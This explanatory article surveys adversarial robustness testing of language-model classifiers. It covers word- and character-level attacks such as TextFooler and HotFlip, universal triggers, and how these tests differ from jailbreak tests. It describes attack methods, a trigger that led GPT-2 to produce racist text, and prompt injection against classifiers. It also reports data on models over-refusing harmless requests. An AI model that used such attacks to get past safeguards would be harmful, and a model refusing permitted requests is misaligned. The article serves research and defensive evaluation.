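# Adversarial robustness testing of language models on classification tasks

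## What is tested: classification tasks, perturbed inputs and the right answer

Adversarial robustness testing on classification tasks measures how reliably a language model labels text correctly when the wording changes. A tester takes texts with known labels, edits them in ways that should either preserve the correct label or change it in a known way, and counts the model's mistakes on the edited texts.

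In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) describe a film review that complains of terrible acting, a terrible plot and a terrible choice of actors. Their classifier, a small neural network trained on reviews from the film site IMDB, labelled it negative with 78% confidence. They then swapped each "terrible" for "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" for "regarded" and "kids" for "youngsters". The classifier labelled the altered review positive with 59.8% confidence. When 20 volunteers labelled 100 reviews altered in this way, 92.3% of their responses matched the original label.

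In a case like this, the right answer stayed the same and the model's answer changed, so the model's label depended on word choices that have no bearing on whether the reviewer liked the film. The classifier's 90% accuracy on ordinary test reviews would not reveal this problem on its own. The case doesn't show that the model gets most reviews wrong, or that anyone is trying to fool it.

A perturbation is any change to an input text, such as a typo, a synonym, a paraphrase or an added sentence. It is label-preserving if the original label still holds for a human reader. An adversarial example is a perturbed text whose correct label is still known and which the model gets wrong. An attack is a procedure that searches for perturbations that make a model fail. An attack need not involve a real attacker. For instance, *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) ran attacks on language models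 to imitate the typos and odd phrasings of ordinary users.

### The tasks

Much of this testing uses datasets from GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a collection of nine English sentence-understanding tasks. In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) drew all nine from existing datasets and set up a common website for scoring. Robustness work often uses five of the nine. In the table, the MNLI, RTE and QQP examples are illustrations rather than items from the datasets, and the QNLI sentence is shortened.

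| Dataset | Input | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | A sentence from a film review | positive, negative | "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable": negative |
| MNLI | A premise and a hypothesis, with premises from ten sources including fiction, transcribed speech and government reports | entailment, neutral, contradiction | "The committee met twice in March" / "The committee has never met": contradiction |
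| RTE | A premise and a hypothesis, from news and Wikipedia | entailment, not entailment | "The company opened a factory in Ohio" / "The company makes cars": not entailment |
| QNLI | A question and a sentence from Wikipedia | contains the answer, does not | "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" / "In 1880 his uncles paid for Tesla to leave Gospić for Prague": contains it |
| QQP | Two questions from the website Quora | duplicate, not duplicate | "How can I learn to swim as an adult?" / "What is the best way for an adult to learn swimming?": duplicate |

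SST-2 is a sentiment task and QQP a paraphrase task. The other three are natural language inference (NLI) tasks. In the full form of NLI, a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. RTE merges the last two into one label. Wang and colleagues created QNLI from a question-answering dataset by pairing each question with each sentence of the paragraph that contains its answer.

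The datasets differ a lot in size, with 393,000 training pairs in MNLI and 2,500 in RTE. GLUE's test sets are scored through its website, which is awkward for testing many variants of each item, so robustness testers often use the public development sets instead. RTE's development set has only 277 pairs, so a single changed answer moves accuracy by more than a third of a percentage point.

A model can also answer correctly on these datasets without using the whole input. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, trained a simple classifier on only the hypotheses of MNLI. It reached 54.3% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing, partly because annotators tended to use negation words when writing contradictions. A perturbation that leaves such cues in place may not reveal that a model relies on them.

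### How a language model gives a label

There are two common ways to get a label out of a language model, and they affect what a tester can perturb and measure.

Fine-tuning starts with a model such as BERT or RoBERTa, already trained on large amounts of text, and adds a final layer with one output per label (three for MNLI, two for SST-2). Further training on labelled examples adapts the model to the task. The softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities that sum to one, and the label with the highest probability is the model's answer.

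Prompting skips the task-specific training. The input is an instruction followed by the sample, sometimes with a few solved examples in between. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis asked for a one-word answer (entailment, neutral or contradiction) and, for the models they ran themselves, took whichever of the three words had the highest probability. Some of the models they accessed through a company's servers returned no probabilities, so they could score only the word the model produced.

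Neither fine-tuning nor prompting is clearly ahead on clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed inputs that a model classifies correctly. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's tests, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small model from 2019, got 87.8% on MNLI. Qwen3.8-27B, a much larger open-weight model that they prompted without examples, got 88.9%, and GPT-4o got 81.5%. But on RTE, which has little training data, RoBERTa got only 70.8%, while Qwen got 91.3%.

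With a prompted model, a tester can perturb the instruction as well as the sample. The model may also drift towards one answer word when its input looks strange. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun from MNLI items, a perturbation that doesn't preserve labels and isn't meant to. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then gave the same answer to 87% of the items, up from 52% on clean text. It kept 22% of its above-chance performance by raw accuracy, but 49% after they corrected for its general preference for one word. Part of a fall in accuracy can therefore come from a shift in the default answer while the model still uses some of the information needed for the task.

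### The formal definition

Zhu and colleagues write the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathcal{L}[f_\theta(x+\delta);\, y]$$

- $x$ is the original text and $y$ its true label.
- $\delta$ is the perturbation, and $x+\delta$ is the text after the edit. The plus sign stands for "with this edit applied", not for arithmetic.
- $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of perturbations that the tester allows.
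- $f_\theta$ is the model, $\theta$ stands for its parameters (the numbers fixed in training), and $f_\theta(x+\delta)$ is its output on the edited text.
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the true label.
- $\max$ means: among all allowed perturbations, find the one with the highest loss.

A common choice of loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true label. In the film review above, the probability of "negative" fell from 0.78 to 0.402, so the loss rose from about 0.25 to about 0.91. With two labels, the answer becomes wrong once the loss passes 0.69, because the true label's probability is then below one half. An attack that raises the loss but doesn't push it past that point has found no adversarial example. There are usually too many allowed edits to try them all, so a failed search doesn't prove that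 no adversarial example exists.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) uses a slightly different condition: the model's label for the edited text must differ from its label for the original, and a similarity score between the two texts must stay at or above a threshold. Because this compares two of the model's own labels, it matches the definition above only if the model labelled the original correctly. Alzantot and colleagues ensured this by attacking only texts that their models had classified correctly.

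Most of the difficulty is in $\mathcal{C}$. Alzantot and colleagues defined it to allow changes to at most 20% of the words in a review, each replaced by a word with a similar meaning. A tester wants the altered example to be close to the original and a human to still judge the stated answer correct (Jia and Liang, 2017, *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*). A program can easily count changed words, but it can only approximate the human judgement. In *DecisionRobust* (2026), a text and image benchmark for decision models, label checks excluded many apparent successes.

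### Access to the model, and worst case against average case

An attack's search method depends on its access to the model. A tester who has the model's parameters can compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each part of the input shifted slightly. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used gradients to choose character substitutions, estimating the effect of every possible substitution with one forward and one backward pass through the model. A tester who sees only the model's outputs must try a substitution to learn its effect. For a 200-character text and an alphabet of 70 symbols, trying every substitution takes about 14,000 queries to pick one edit.

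Output-only attacks need fewer queries because they narrow the candidates first. Jin and colleagues rank words by how much the model's score changes when they delete each one, then work down the list. Against BERT, their attack needed an average of 166 queries for review sentences of about 20 words and 1,134 for full reviews of about 215 words.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the model, and black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing about it but can send queries. It also separates black-box attacks in which the attacker sees confidence scores from those in which the attacker sees only the final label. An attack on a hosted chat model that returns a single word is of the second kind, which makes it harder to search for an input that fools the model. White-box access is a strong assumption, which NIST makes mainly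 to test a system against the worst case.

Attacks test the worst case, whatever their access to the model, while random noise tests the average case. Accuracy can differ greatly between the two. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. With far smaller distortions, chosen to raise the network's error, accuracy was 0%.

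Jin and colleagues found a comparable result for text. BERT classified 86.0% of their film-review sentences correctly before any edits. Accuracy fell to 11.5% when they used their attack to choose which words to replace, but only to 68.3% when they chose the same proportion of words at random. These figures understate the gap between targeted and random edits, because the random condition still included a search for the most damaging replacement for each word.

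Whether a tester should use a worst-case or an average-case score depends on the question they want to answer. A worst-case score shows that damaging edits exist and that a given search can find them, but not how often a user would type one by accident. This is a problem for Zhu and colleagues, who use a worst-case search to represent everyday mistakes. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) measures the average case by sampling 200 random perturbations, such as keyboard typos or format changes, for each example. That gives a better idea of ordinary use, but the study kept only tasks on which perturbations already lowered performance by more than 1%, so its results can't show how common such losses are.

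### Why text is harder than images

Pixel values are close to continuous, so an attack can shift thousands of them by amounts too small to see without changing what the picture shows. Words come from a finite list, so a gradient may point in a direction where there is no word. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) handled this by choosing the dictionary word that best matched the direction of the gradient. In one successful attack, they replaced the opening "I" of a negative review with "Excellent". The classifier mislabeled the result, "Excellent wouldn't rent this one", which is no longer a grammatical sentence.

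Readers can also see every edit, and a single word can reverse the meaning. Changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" changes the right label, so the model's prediction should change too. Whether an edit preserves the right label also depends on the task. Jin and colleagues point out that replacing "kid" with "girl" may not change a sentence's sentiment, but if the premise mentions only a kid, making that replacement in the hypothesis changes the right label from entailment to neutral.

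Strict rules on meaning help preserve the right answer, but they also limit how many adversarial examples a test can find. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to be close in meaning to the original word and the same part of speech, and they barred changes to common function words. With at most two replacements per sentence, they could then fool their classifier on only 41 SST sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. The "enigma" sentence in the table is one of them, and changing "good" to "terrific" was enough. A low failure rate can therefore reflect a robust model or a very restrictive $\mathcal{C}$, and you can't tell which from the rate alone.

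### Origins

Researchers were fooling spam filters with altered emails by 2004, according to NIST. The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 work on images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a fast way to produce such images from the gradient. In the best-known early result on language, Jia and Liang (2017) added a distracting sentence to the end of a paragraph in a reading comprehension task. The average F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36% across sixteen published systems.

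Some attacks on text classifiers came before Jia and Liang's paper, though histories often put them after it. Papernot and colleagues attacked a film-review classifier in 2016, changing about 9 words in an average review of 71, and *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (2017) came out three months before Jia and Liang's. Serious attention to meaning came later, with the word-replacement attacks of Alzantot and colleagues and of Jin and colleagues.

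*JevAdvBench* (2026), a benchmark for models trained to give calibrated decisions, reports that the classic edits to a single text have little effect on the models it tests. Attacks that were highly effective against models in 2019 may therefore be weak tests of current models.

### The order of decisions

A tester first has to decide what counts as a failure, because wrong labels and harmful answers require different tests. The tester then chooses whether to perturb characters and words, whole sentences, or the instruction and format around the sample. Before scoring, someone has to check that the original labels are still correct for the perturbed inputs, because otherwise a model's correct answer would be recorded as a failure.

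The tester also chooses between a fixed test set, whose perturbed examples are made once and given unchanged to every model, and an adaptive attack, which runs a new search against each model. The labels in a fixed set need checking only once. An adaptive attack produces new texts for every model, so the tester has to check the labels again after each attack.

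## Deciding the aim: wrong answers or harmful output

Researchers use "adversarial testing" both for the classification tests described above and for jailbreak tests, which measure whether someone can get a model to produce content its developer has forbidden, such as help with a violent crime. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past the model's safeguards.

Tests for wrong answers and tests for harmful output both report an "attack success rate", so their results are easy to confuse. The choice between them affects which edits are fair, how to score the answers and what to do about a bad result.

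### What counts as a failure

A typo in "terrible" might lead a model to call a hostile film review positive. That output is a failure because it's false, though the word itself is harmless. When a model gives instructions for making a weapon, the failure is worse if the instructions are accurate.

| | Classification test | Jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | A wrong label | Output that breaks a content policy |
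| How the tester recognises it | By comparing the model's label with a known correct label | By having people or other models judge the output |
| What the edited input must preserve | The correct label, or a known change to it | The forbidden aim, but not the wording |
| Who might cause the failure | Often nobody in particular, only a careless typist | Someone who wants the forbidden content |
| A refusal to answer | Usually a failure | Usually a pass |
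| Typical repair | Training on perturbed examples | Training the model to refuse, or filtering its inputs and outputs |
| Side effect of a clumsy repair | Lower clean accuracy | Refusal of harmless requests |

The limits on editing differ because a classifier's correct answer depends on its input, while a ban on harmful output applies to every input. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that researchers therefore almost always let jailbreak attackers write any prompt they like. Some prompts are still poor tests. For example, asking a model to repeat harmful text reveals no new weakness when the model complies.

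Rando and colleagues argue that this makes jailbreaks harder to study than misclassification, which has a clear goal, bounded edits and a simple score. Their contrast fits images better than text, where people also have to judge whether an edit preserves the label. But that judgement concerns only the input, while a jailbreak test requires someone to judge every output of every model.

Judging whether output is harmful requires a complex scoring process. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 prompts covering eleven kinds of harm. Several language models, calibrated against human ratings, scored each response using a written standard for whether it made the harm seem legitimate and whether it helped someone carry it out. These judges still tended to mark safe responses as unsafe, and the researchers had to leave one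 of their twelve attacks out of the results because of a limitation in the scoring system.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists three common reasons for testing a model's robustness, and defence against a real attacker is only one of them. Another is to compare machines with people, because small edits can reduce a classifier to guessing even on a task where it normally beats humans. A company that counts complaints in customer messages may just want to know how typos affect the count.

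A worst-case score is more useful if there is an adversary, and an average-case score is more useful if there isn't. Edits that make the text look strange are fair if someone is trying to cause the failure, but not if the concern is careless typing.

The two problems also have different fixes. A developer can retrain a sentiment classifier on perturbed reviews and check whether its accuracy improves on new perturbed reviews. For jailbreaks, Rando and colleagues list training against known attacks and adding external filters, among other defences. They warn that a model can look safe by refusing everything. On a classification test, a model that refused every input would score very poorly.

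### Two attack success rates

Suppose a model has a 30% attack success rate on both a classification test and a jailbreak test. In the classification test, the attack caused the model to mislabel 30% of the inputs it had originally labeled correctly. In the jailbreak test, 30% of the forbidden requests produced output that a judge considered harmful. Neither rate is evidence about the other, and it would make no sense to call the model equally robust on both tests.

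The attack success rate for classification excludes items that the model got wrong before the attack, while a jailbreak rate usually includes prompts that would have worked without any jailbreak. Maple and colleagues found that 18.65% of responses to jailbreak prompts were unsafe, compared with 11.08% of responses to the same requests in plain form. They therefore report the difference, 7.57 percentage points, which they call the Resilience Gap.

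Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it, possibly because they refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it requests. The attack success rate on a classification task can't show this kind of improvement, because it counts only right answers that turn wrong.

Jailbreak rates are often not comparable even with each other. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a published comparison in which one jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of prompts and another on 31%. The first method generated 392 responses per prompt and chose the most promising one, while the second generated only one. If each try has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent tries have a 98% chance of at least one success. The comparison therefore couldn't show which method was better.

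The judge's errors can also make equally safe models look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give harmful output on half the prompts, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's outputs. But it raises more false alarms on one model and misses more harmful output from the other, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. A classification test can also have wrong labels, but if the test set is fixed, they are the same for every model.

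The requests used to test for harmful output may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten prompts that an earlier study had used to test for forbidden political activity. They found that answering would clearly break the developer's policy in one case, would be borderline in seven, and would plainly be allowed in two. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in this category, so many of the "successes" may have been ordinary answers to acceptable questions.

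### Models that do well on one test and badly on the other

The best current evidence that a model can have one property without the other comes from *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), which reports results from both kinds of test on more than 120 models. The classification score is the average accuracy on AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, two fixed sets of perturbed GLUE items. The jailbreak score is the average share of attempts that a model resisted across three tests, one of which is an adaptive attack. The paper also reports how often models answered harmless requests that they might mistake for harmful ones. Higher is better in every column below.

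| Model | Perturbed classification | Jailbreak resistance, all three tests | Adaptive jailbreak test alone | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.6 | 98.5 | 96.0 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.2 | 70.3 | 20.0 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.6 | 90.2 | 75.0 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 69.8 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 79.6 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 67.6 | 47.8 | 2.0 | 94.0 |
| GPT-4o | 62.6 | 51.4 | 5.0 | 94.4 |

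Deniz and colleagues label the first three models "Claude-4.5", "Gemini 3" and "GPT-5" in their main tables, but these are the smaller models in those families. They ran the tests in late 2025, so the scores don't measure the companies' best models today.

Among the 20 models with the highest overall scores, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the worst at classifying perturbed text and Gemini 3 Flash was the best, but Claude resisted far more jailbreaks than Gemini. Llama scored six points higher than Claude on classification but resisted fewer than half as many jailbreaks.

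Some of the contrast comes from the design of the tests. The classification items were fixed in advance, and an adaptive attack might have lowered those scores too. Gemini scored about 95 on each of the other two jailbreak tests, so its low average is almost entirely due to the adaptive one. But even without the adaptive test, Llama's jailbreak average would be 71 and Claude's would be nearly 100, the reverse of their order on classification.

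Across those 20 models, the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.05. That probably understates the link, because the ranking uses an average that includes both scores, so a model that is weak on one needs strength elsewhere to make the top 20. Across the 42 models in the paper's extended table, which includes many small ones, the correlation is about 0.4, or about 0.3 without four models that scored below 40 on classification after distillation (training on another model's outputs). For comparison, Deniz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between the classification score and accuracy on text rewritten in unusual styles.

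Jailbreak resistance is more closely tied to refusing. Its correlation with the share of harmless requests answered was −0.39, so models that resisted more jailbreaks also tended to refuse more harmless requests. A tendency to refuse does not help a model classify a review as positive or negative.

Older results are consistent with this. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability, found that AdvGLUE scores were about as closely tied to capability as scores on the ordinary GLUE tasks. For three kinds of jailbreak, the correlation between capability and resistance was negative, from about −0.2 to −0.75. More capable models were therefore better at labelling perturbed text but often easier to jailbreak. This pattern held among the models of the time and could change as developers put more effort into refusal training.

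Distillation can also affect one property far more than the other. When Deniz and colleagues compared Llama3.1-8B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the classification score fell from 56.9 to 2.6, but the jailbreak score only from 55.4 to 43.9. They argue that this kind of training makes a model overconfident and so more sensitive to small edits. That may be part of the reason, but guessing would get almost half of these items right, so a score of 2.6 suggests that many replies contained no usable label.

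### Universal triggers: one method for both aims

Tests for wrong labels and tests for harmful output have a common ancestor in the universal trigger, a short string of words or characters that pushes a model towards a chosen output when someone adds it to almost any input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, wrote the search for one as:

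$$\arg\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y},\, f(t_{adv};\, t))\right]$$

- $t$ is a text from the dataset $\mathcal{T}$, and $t_{adv}$ is the trigger placed in front of it.
- $f(t_{adv};\, t)$ is the model's output on the two together.
- $\tilde{y}$ is the label that the attacker wants.
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, measured here against the attacker's label.
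- $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over texts, and $\arg\min$ picks the trigger that makes that average smallest.

A universal trigger is optimized across all texts at once to produce a particular wrong label, unlike an ordinary adversarial example. Wallace and colleagues started with a filler word and used gradients to choose replacements that lowered the average loss for that label, much as HotFlip does for a single input.

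The search produced the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" for positive film reviews. Adding it to those reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The researchers had barred words that express sentiment, so a human reader would have no reason to change the label.

Their results on natural language inference need more careful interpretation. Putting "nobody" in front of the hypothesis cut accuracy on entailment items from about 90% to 0.5% or less for three models. But "nobody" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so a person might also judge that the entailment no longer holds. "Championship" is better evidence because it doesn't negate anything, and it still cut accuracy to below 1% for all three models.

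The triggers also exposed a shortcut similar to the negation words in MNLI. "Nobody" was the word most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI, the dataset used to train these models. Finding such a shortcut helps people understand a classifier, whether or not anyone would attack it.

Wallace and colleagues then used the same search on GPT-2, an early language model that continues the text it receives. They replaced the target label with a collection of racist statements and found a trigger that led the model to produce racist text. There were no correct labels to check the outputs against, so they read 100 outputs themselves. They judged 98% to be racial or offensive and 63% to contain an explicitly racist statement. The success rate therefore differs by 35 percentage points depending on which definition is used, a problem that didn't arise when they counted wrong sentiment labels.

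Later work on classifiers looked for less conspicuous triggers. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports triggers that were effective and looked natural to people. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) looks for such triggers in sentiment analysis and also retrains models on the ones it finds. Natural wording helps a real attacker avoid detection. When there's no attacker, it matters because ordinary users are unlikely to type a trigger like "zoning tapping fiennes".

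Automated search remains the usual way to attack a text classifier, but Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger jailbreaks by hand than programs do.

### When a wrong label is a security failure

The distinction between wrong answers and harmful output is less clear when a classifier is meant to stop something harmful. If a spam filter labels a fraudulent message legitimate, that is both a wrong answer and a security failure. The same is true of errors by phishing filters and the moderation models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Wallace and colleagues give the example of someone adding a sentence to a fake news article so that a detector accepts it.

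*DecisionRobust* includes tasks of this kind. It searched for edits that fooled one model, Jev, and then tested the same edited texts on five others. In classifying text messages as spam or not spam, at least one edit fooled Jev on 81.2% of the messages it had originally classified correctly. The figure fell to 64.6% when an edit counted as a success only if two other language models still recovered the original label. With this check, the figures for the five other models ranged from 10.2% to 43.9%. In identifying unsafe content, all six models had rates between 50% and 60% without the check, and between 15% and 36% with it.

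These rates count errors in both directions, but a spammer gains only when spam gets through. Sending a legitimate message to the spam folder is also a failure, but it has different consequences. Someone testing a security classifier should therefore report the two kinds of error separately.

The limits on editing also change with the aim. A spammer can rewrite the whole message as long as it still works as spam, so a test that allows only a few changed words will miss many realistic attacks.

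An attacker can also use prompt injection, which means putting instructions to the model in the text it classifies. In *DecisionRobust*, GLiNER2.5-Decide-340M was the hardest model to fool with perturbations, with an attack success rate of 11.4%, but injections got it to give the attacker's chosen wrong answer 55.3% of the time. Both figures come from attacks selected because they worked on several models, so they don't estimate how often such attacks succeed in general. They do show that a perturbation test is not enough for a classifier that reads messages from strangers.

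Jailbreak tests also depend on classifiers, because the judge that decides whether an output is harmful is usually a classifier. Rando and colleagues point out that judges can be vulnerable to attack. They also warn that a defence that filters output the same way the judge does can get a nearly perfect score while both miss the same harmful text. Testing the judge on reworded outputs with known labels would be an ordinary classification test.

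### One term or two

Some researchers use "adversarial robustness" to cover both wrong answers and harmful output. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, uses that heading for AdvGLUE, a jailbreak benchmark and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. There are good reasons to group them, since in each case a tester looks for inputs that make a model fail, and a search method developed for one aim can serve another, as it did for Wallace and colleagues. Mistakes also carry over. Rando and colleagues describe how researchers overestimated defences for image classifiers by testing them too weakly, and see the same happening with jailbreak defences.

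The argument against a shared name is that it encourages people to mistake one result for the other. Even Deniz and colleagues, who score the two properties separately, describe AdvGLUE in their list of tests as "jailbreak prompts". Its items are film reviews, pairs of questions and similar texts, none of which is an attempt to obtain forbidden content.

The umbrella term is reasonable for a field of research, but a score needs a more specific name. Averaging the two aiXamine scores would give Claude Haiku 4.5 about 80 and Gemini 3 Flash about 74. Someone using that average to choose a model for sorting customer reviews would pick Claude, although it scored 15.6 points lower than Gemini on the test that resembles their task.

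## Changing characters and words

The smallest perturbations change a few characters or words without altering the structure of the text. A tester can make these changes at random to imitate careless typing, or run an attack that searches for the most damaging ones. Most of the well-known attacks share one design, so this section describes one in detail and then explains how the others differ.

### The four parts of an attack

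Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, describe a software library that builds every attack from four parts:

- The **goal** is the condition for success. For a classifier this is usually any wrong label, though an attack can also aim for a particular one.
- The **transformation** is the kind of edit the attack may try, such as swapping neighbouring letters or replacing a word with a near-synonym.
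- The **constraints** are conditions that the edited text must meet, such as a cap on the number of changed words or a minimum similarity to the original.
- The **search method** decides which edits to try, and in what order.

The transformation and the constraints together define the set $\mathcal{C}$ in the formal definition of an adversarial example. Attacks need a search method because this set is so large. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) point out in *Searching for a Search Method* that a text of $W$ words with $T$ substitutes for each has $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered versions. For a sentence of 20 words with ten substitutes each, that's about $6.7 \times 10^{20}$.

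TextAttack started with 16 published attacks, and its documentation now lists 24. The documentation advises against comparing them directly because each has its own constraints. For example, Morris and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on 3,000 sentences from SST-2, and it classified 77.3% of clean sentences correctly. Accuracy fell to 2.2% under TextFooler but only to 64.6% under HotFlip, although HotFlip uses the model's gradients and TextFooler doesn't. However, this version of HotFlip could change at most two words, and its replacements had to be much closer in meaning to the original words than TextFooler's did. The difference in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of which search is better.

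### TextFooler, step by step

TextFooler is the attack that Jin and colleagues introduced in 2019. It needs the model's confidence scores but not its parameters. It starts by measuring how much each word matters:

$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\backslash w_i})$$

- $X$ is the text, and $X_{\backslash w_i}$ is the same text without the word $w_i$.
- $F_Y$ is the model's confidence in the true label $Y$.
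- $I_{w_i}$ is the importance of the word, which is the confidence lost by deleting it.

If deleting the word changes the model's label, the formula also adds the rise in confidence in the new label, which moves the word up the ranking.

The attack then works through the words in order of importance, skipping "stop words" such as "the" and "when". For each word it does the following:

1. It fetches up to 50 nearby words from an embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar meanings point in similar directions. Jin and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. Their embedding was made for finding synonyms. In an ordinary one, "worst" can sit close to "better", because the two appear in similar sentences.
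2. It drops candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and drops it if a sentence encoder, a separate model that turns whole sentences into lists of numbers, gives too low a similarity score.
4. It queries the target model with the texts that are left. If any of them changes the label, the attack stops and returns the one most similar to the original.
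5. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers confidence in the true label the most, and goes on to the next word.

In an invented example, a classifier labels the review "A charming and clever film, but the ending is slow" positive with a confidence of 0.90, and the tester agrees with the label.

| Stage | Edit | Confidence in "positive" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | delete "charming" | 0.42 | label changes; importance 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
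| Ranking | delete "clever" | 0.70 | importance 0.20 |
| Ranking | delete "film" | 0.88 | importance 0.02 |
| Ranking | delete "ending" | 0.91 | importance −0.01 |
| Ranking | delete "slow" | 0.96 | importance −0.06 |
| Replacing "charming" | "delightful" | 0.88 | label stays |
| Replacing "charming" | "lovely" | 0.83 | label stays |
| Replacing "charming" | "bewitching" | 0.66 | label stays; lowest confidence, so the attack keeps it |
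| Replacing "clever" as well | "smart" | 0.61 | label stays |
| Replacing "clever" as well | "ingenious" | 0.47 | label changes; sentence similarity 0.93 |
| Replacing "clever" as well | "crafty" | 0.38 | label changes; sentence similarity 0.88 |

The attack returns "A bewitching and ingenious film, but the ending is slow", which the model classifies as negative with a confidence of 0.53. Using "crafty" would have produced a more confident wrong label, but "ingenious" keeps the sentence closer to the original. Deleting "charming" also changed the label, but the attack deletes words only to measure their importance and doesn't allow deletion as an edit.

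This took 17 queries: one for the original, ten for deleting each word (including the stop words), and six for the replacements. The search is greedy, meaning it never revisits a replacement. If "lovely" and "smart" together would have changed the model's prediction, TextFooler would have missed that pair.

TextFooler's settings vary between versions. TextAttack's copy requires a word similarity of at least 0.5 rather than 0.7. It sets the sentence similarity threshold at about 0.84 but skips that check for texts of fewer than 15 words, including the review above. Both the original pseudocode and TextAttack's copy compare each new text with the previous version instead of the original text, so several small shifts in meaning can add up to a large one without failing the check.

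### What TextFooler did to BERT in 2019

TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. Jin and colleagues also ran it on longer reviews and on two NLI datasets: SNLI, which is built from image captions, and MNLI. For NLI, they changed only the hypothesis, not the premise.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
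| Yelp (business reviews) | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% |
| MNLI | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% |

The sentence-similarity check had a larger effect on reviews than on NLI. Without it, accuracy on the short film reviews fell further, to 6.2%, and some replacements made no sense, such as "very diction" instead of "very affective" for faces originally described as "very expressive". On SNLI, removing the check only lowered accuracy from 4.0% to 3.6%. Jin and colleagues explain that the encoder is less sensitive to changes of meaning in such short texts. The check is therefore a weaker safeguard for the NLI results, and people need to check whether the original labels still held.

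These numbers are for a model from 2018. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned newer models for classification and ran a gradient-guided word-replacement attack on them. On IMDB reviews that the models had classified correctly, the attack succeeded 64% to 95% of the time against T5 models and 13% to 14% of the time against two Llama models. On SST-2, the rates were 73% to 94% for T5 and about 15% for Llama.

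Model size doesn't explain the difference. On IMDB, the attack succeeded 23% of the time against the smallest OPT model in the study, which has 125 million parameters, and 66% of the time against a T5 model about 88 times as large. OPT and Llama have a different architecture from T5, which may make the attack less effective.

### What the other attacks change

Five other attacks come up often in this literature. The table lists their parts as TextAttack implemented them in 2020. It omits the goal because all five have the same one, which is to cause any wrong label.

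| Attack | Edits | Main constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | typos | at most 30 character edits | rank words, then edit in order |
| TextBugger | typos, look-alike characters, nearby words | sentence similarity of at least 0.8 | rank words, then edit in order |
| BERT-Attack | words proposed by a language model | at most 40% of words; sentence similarity of at least 0.2 | rank words, then edit in order |
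| SememePSO | words with the same entry in a dictionary of meanings | same part of speech | particle swarm |
| HotFlip (word version) | words chosen by gradient | at most two words; word similarity of at least 0.8; same part of speech | beam search |

**DeepWordBug** and **TextBugger** look for important words much as TextFooler does, but mainly misspell them. In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) found that DeepWordBug's simple character edits cut average accuracy by 68% for a network that read whole words and by 48% for one that read characters.

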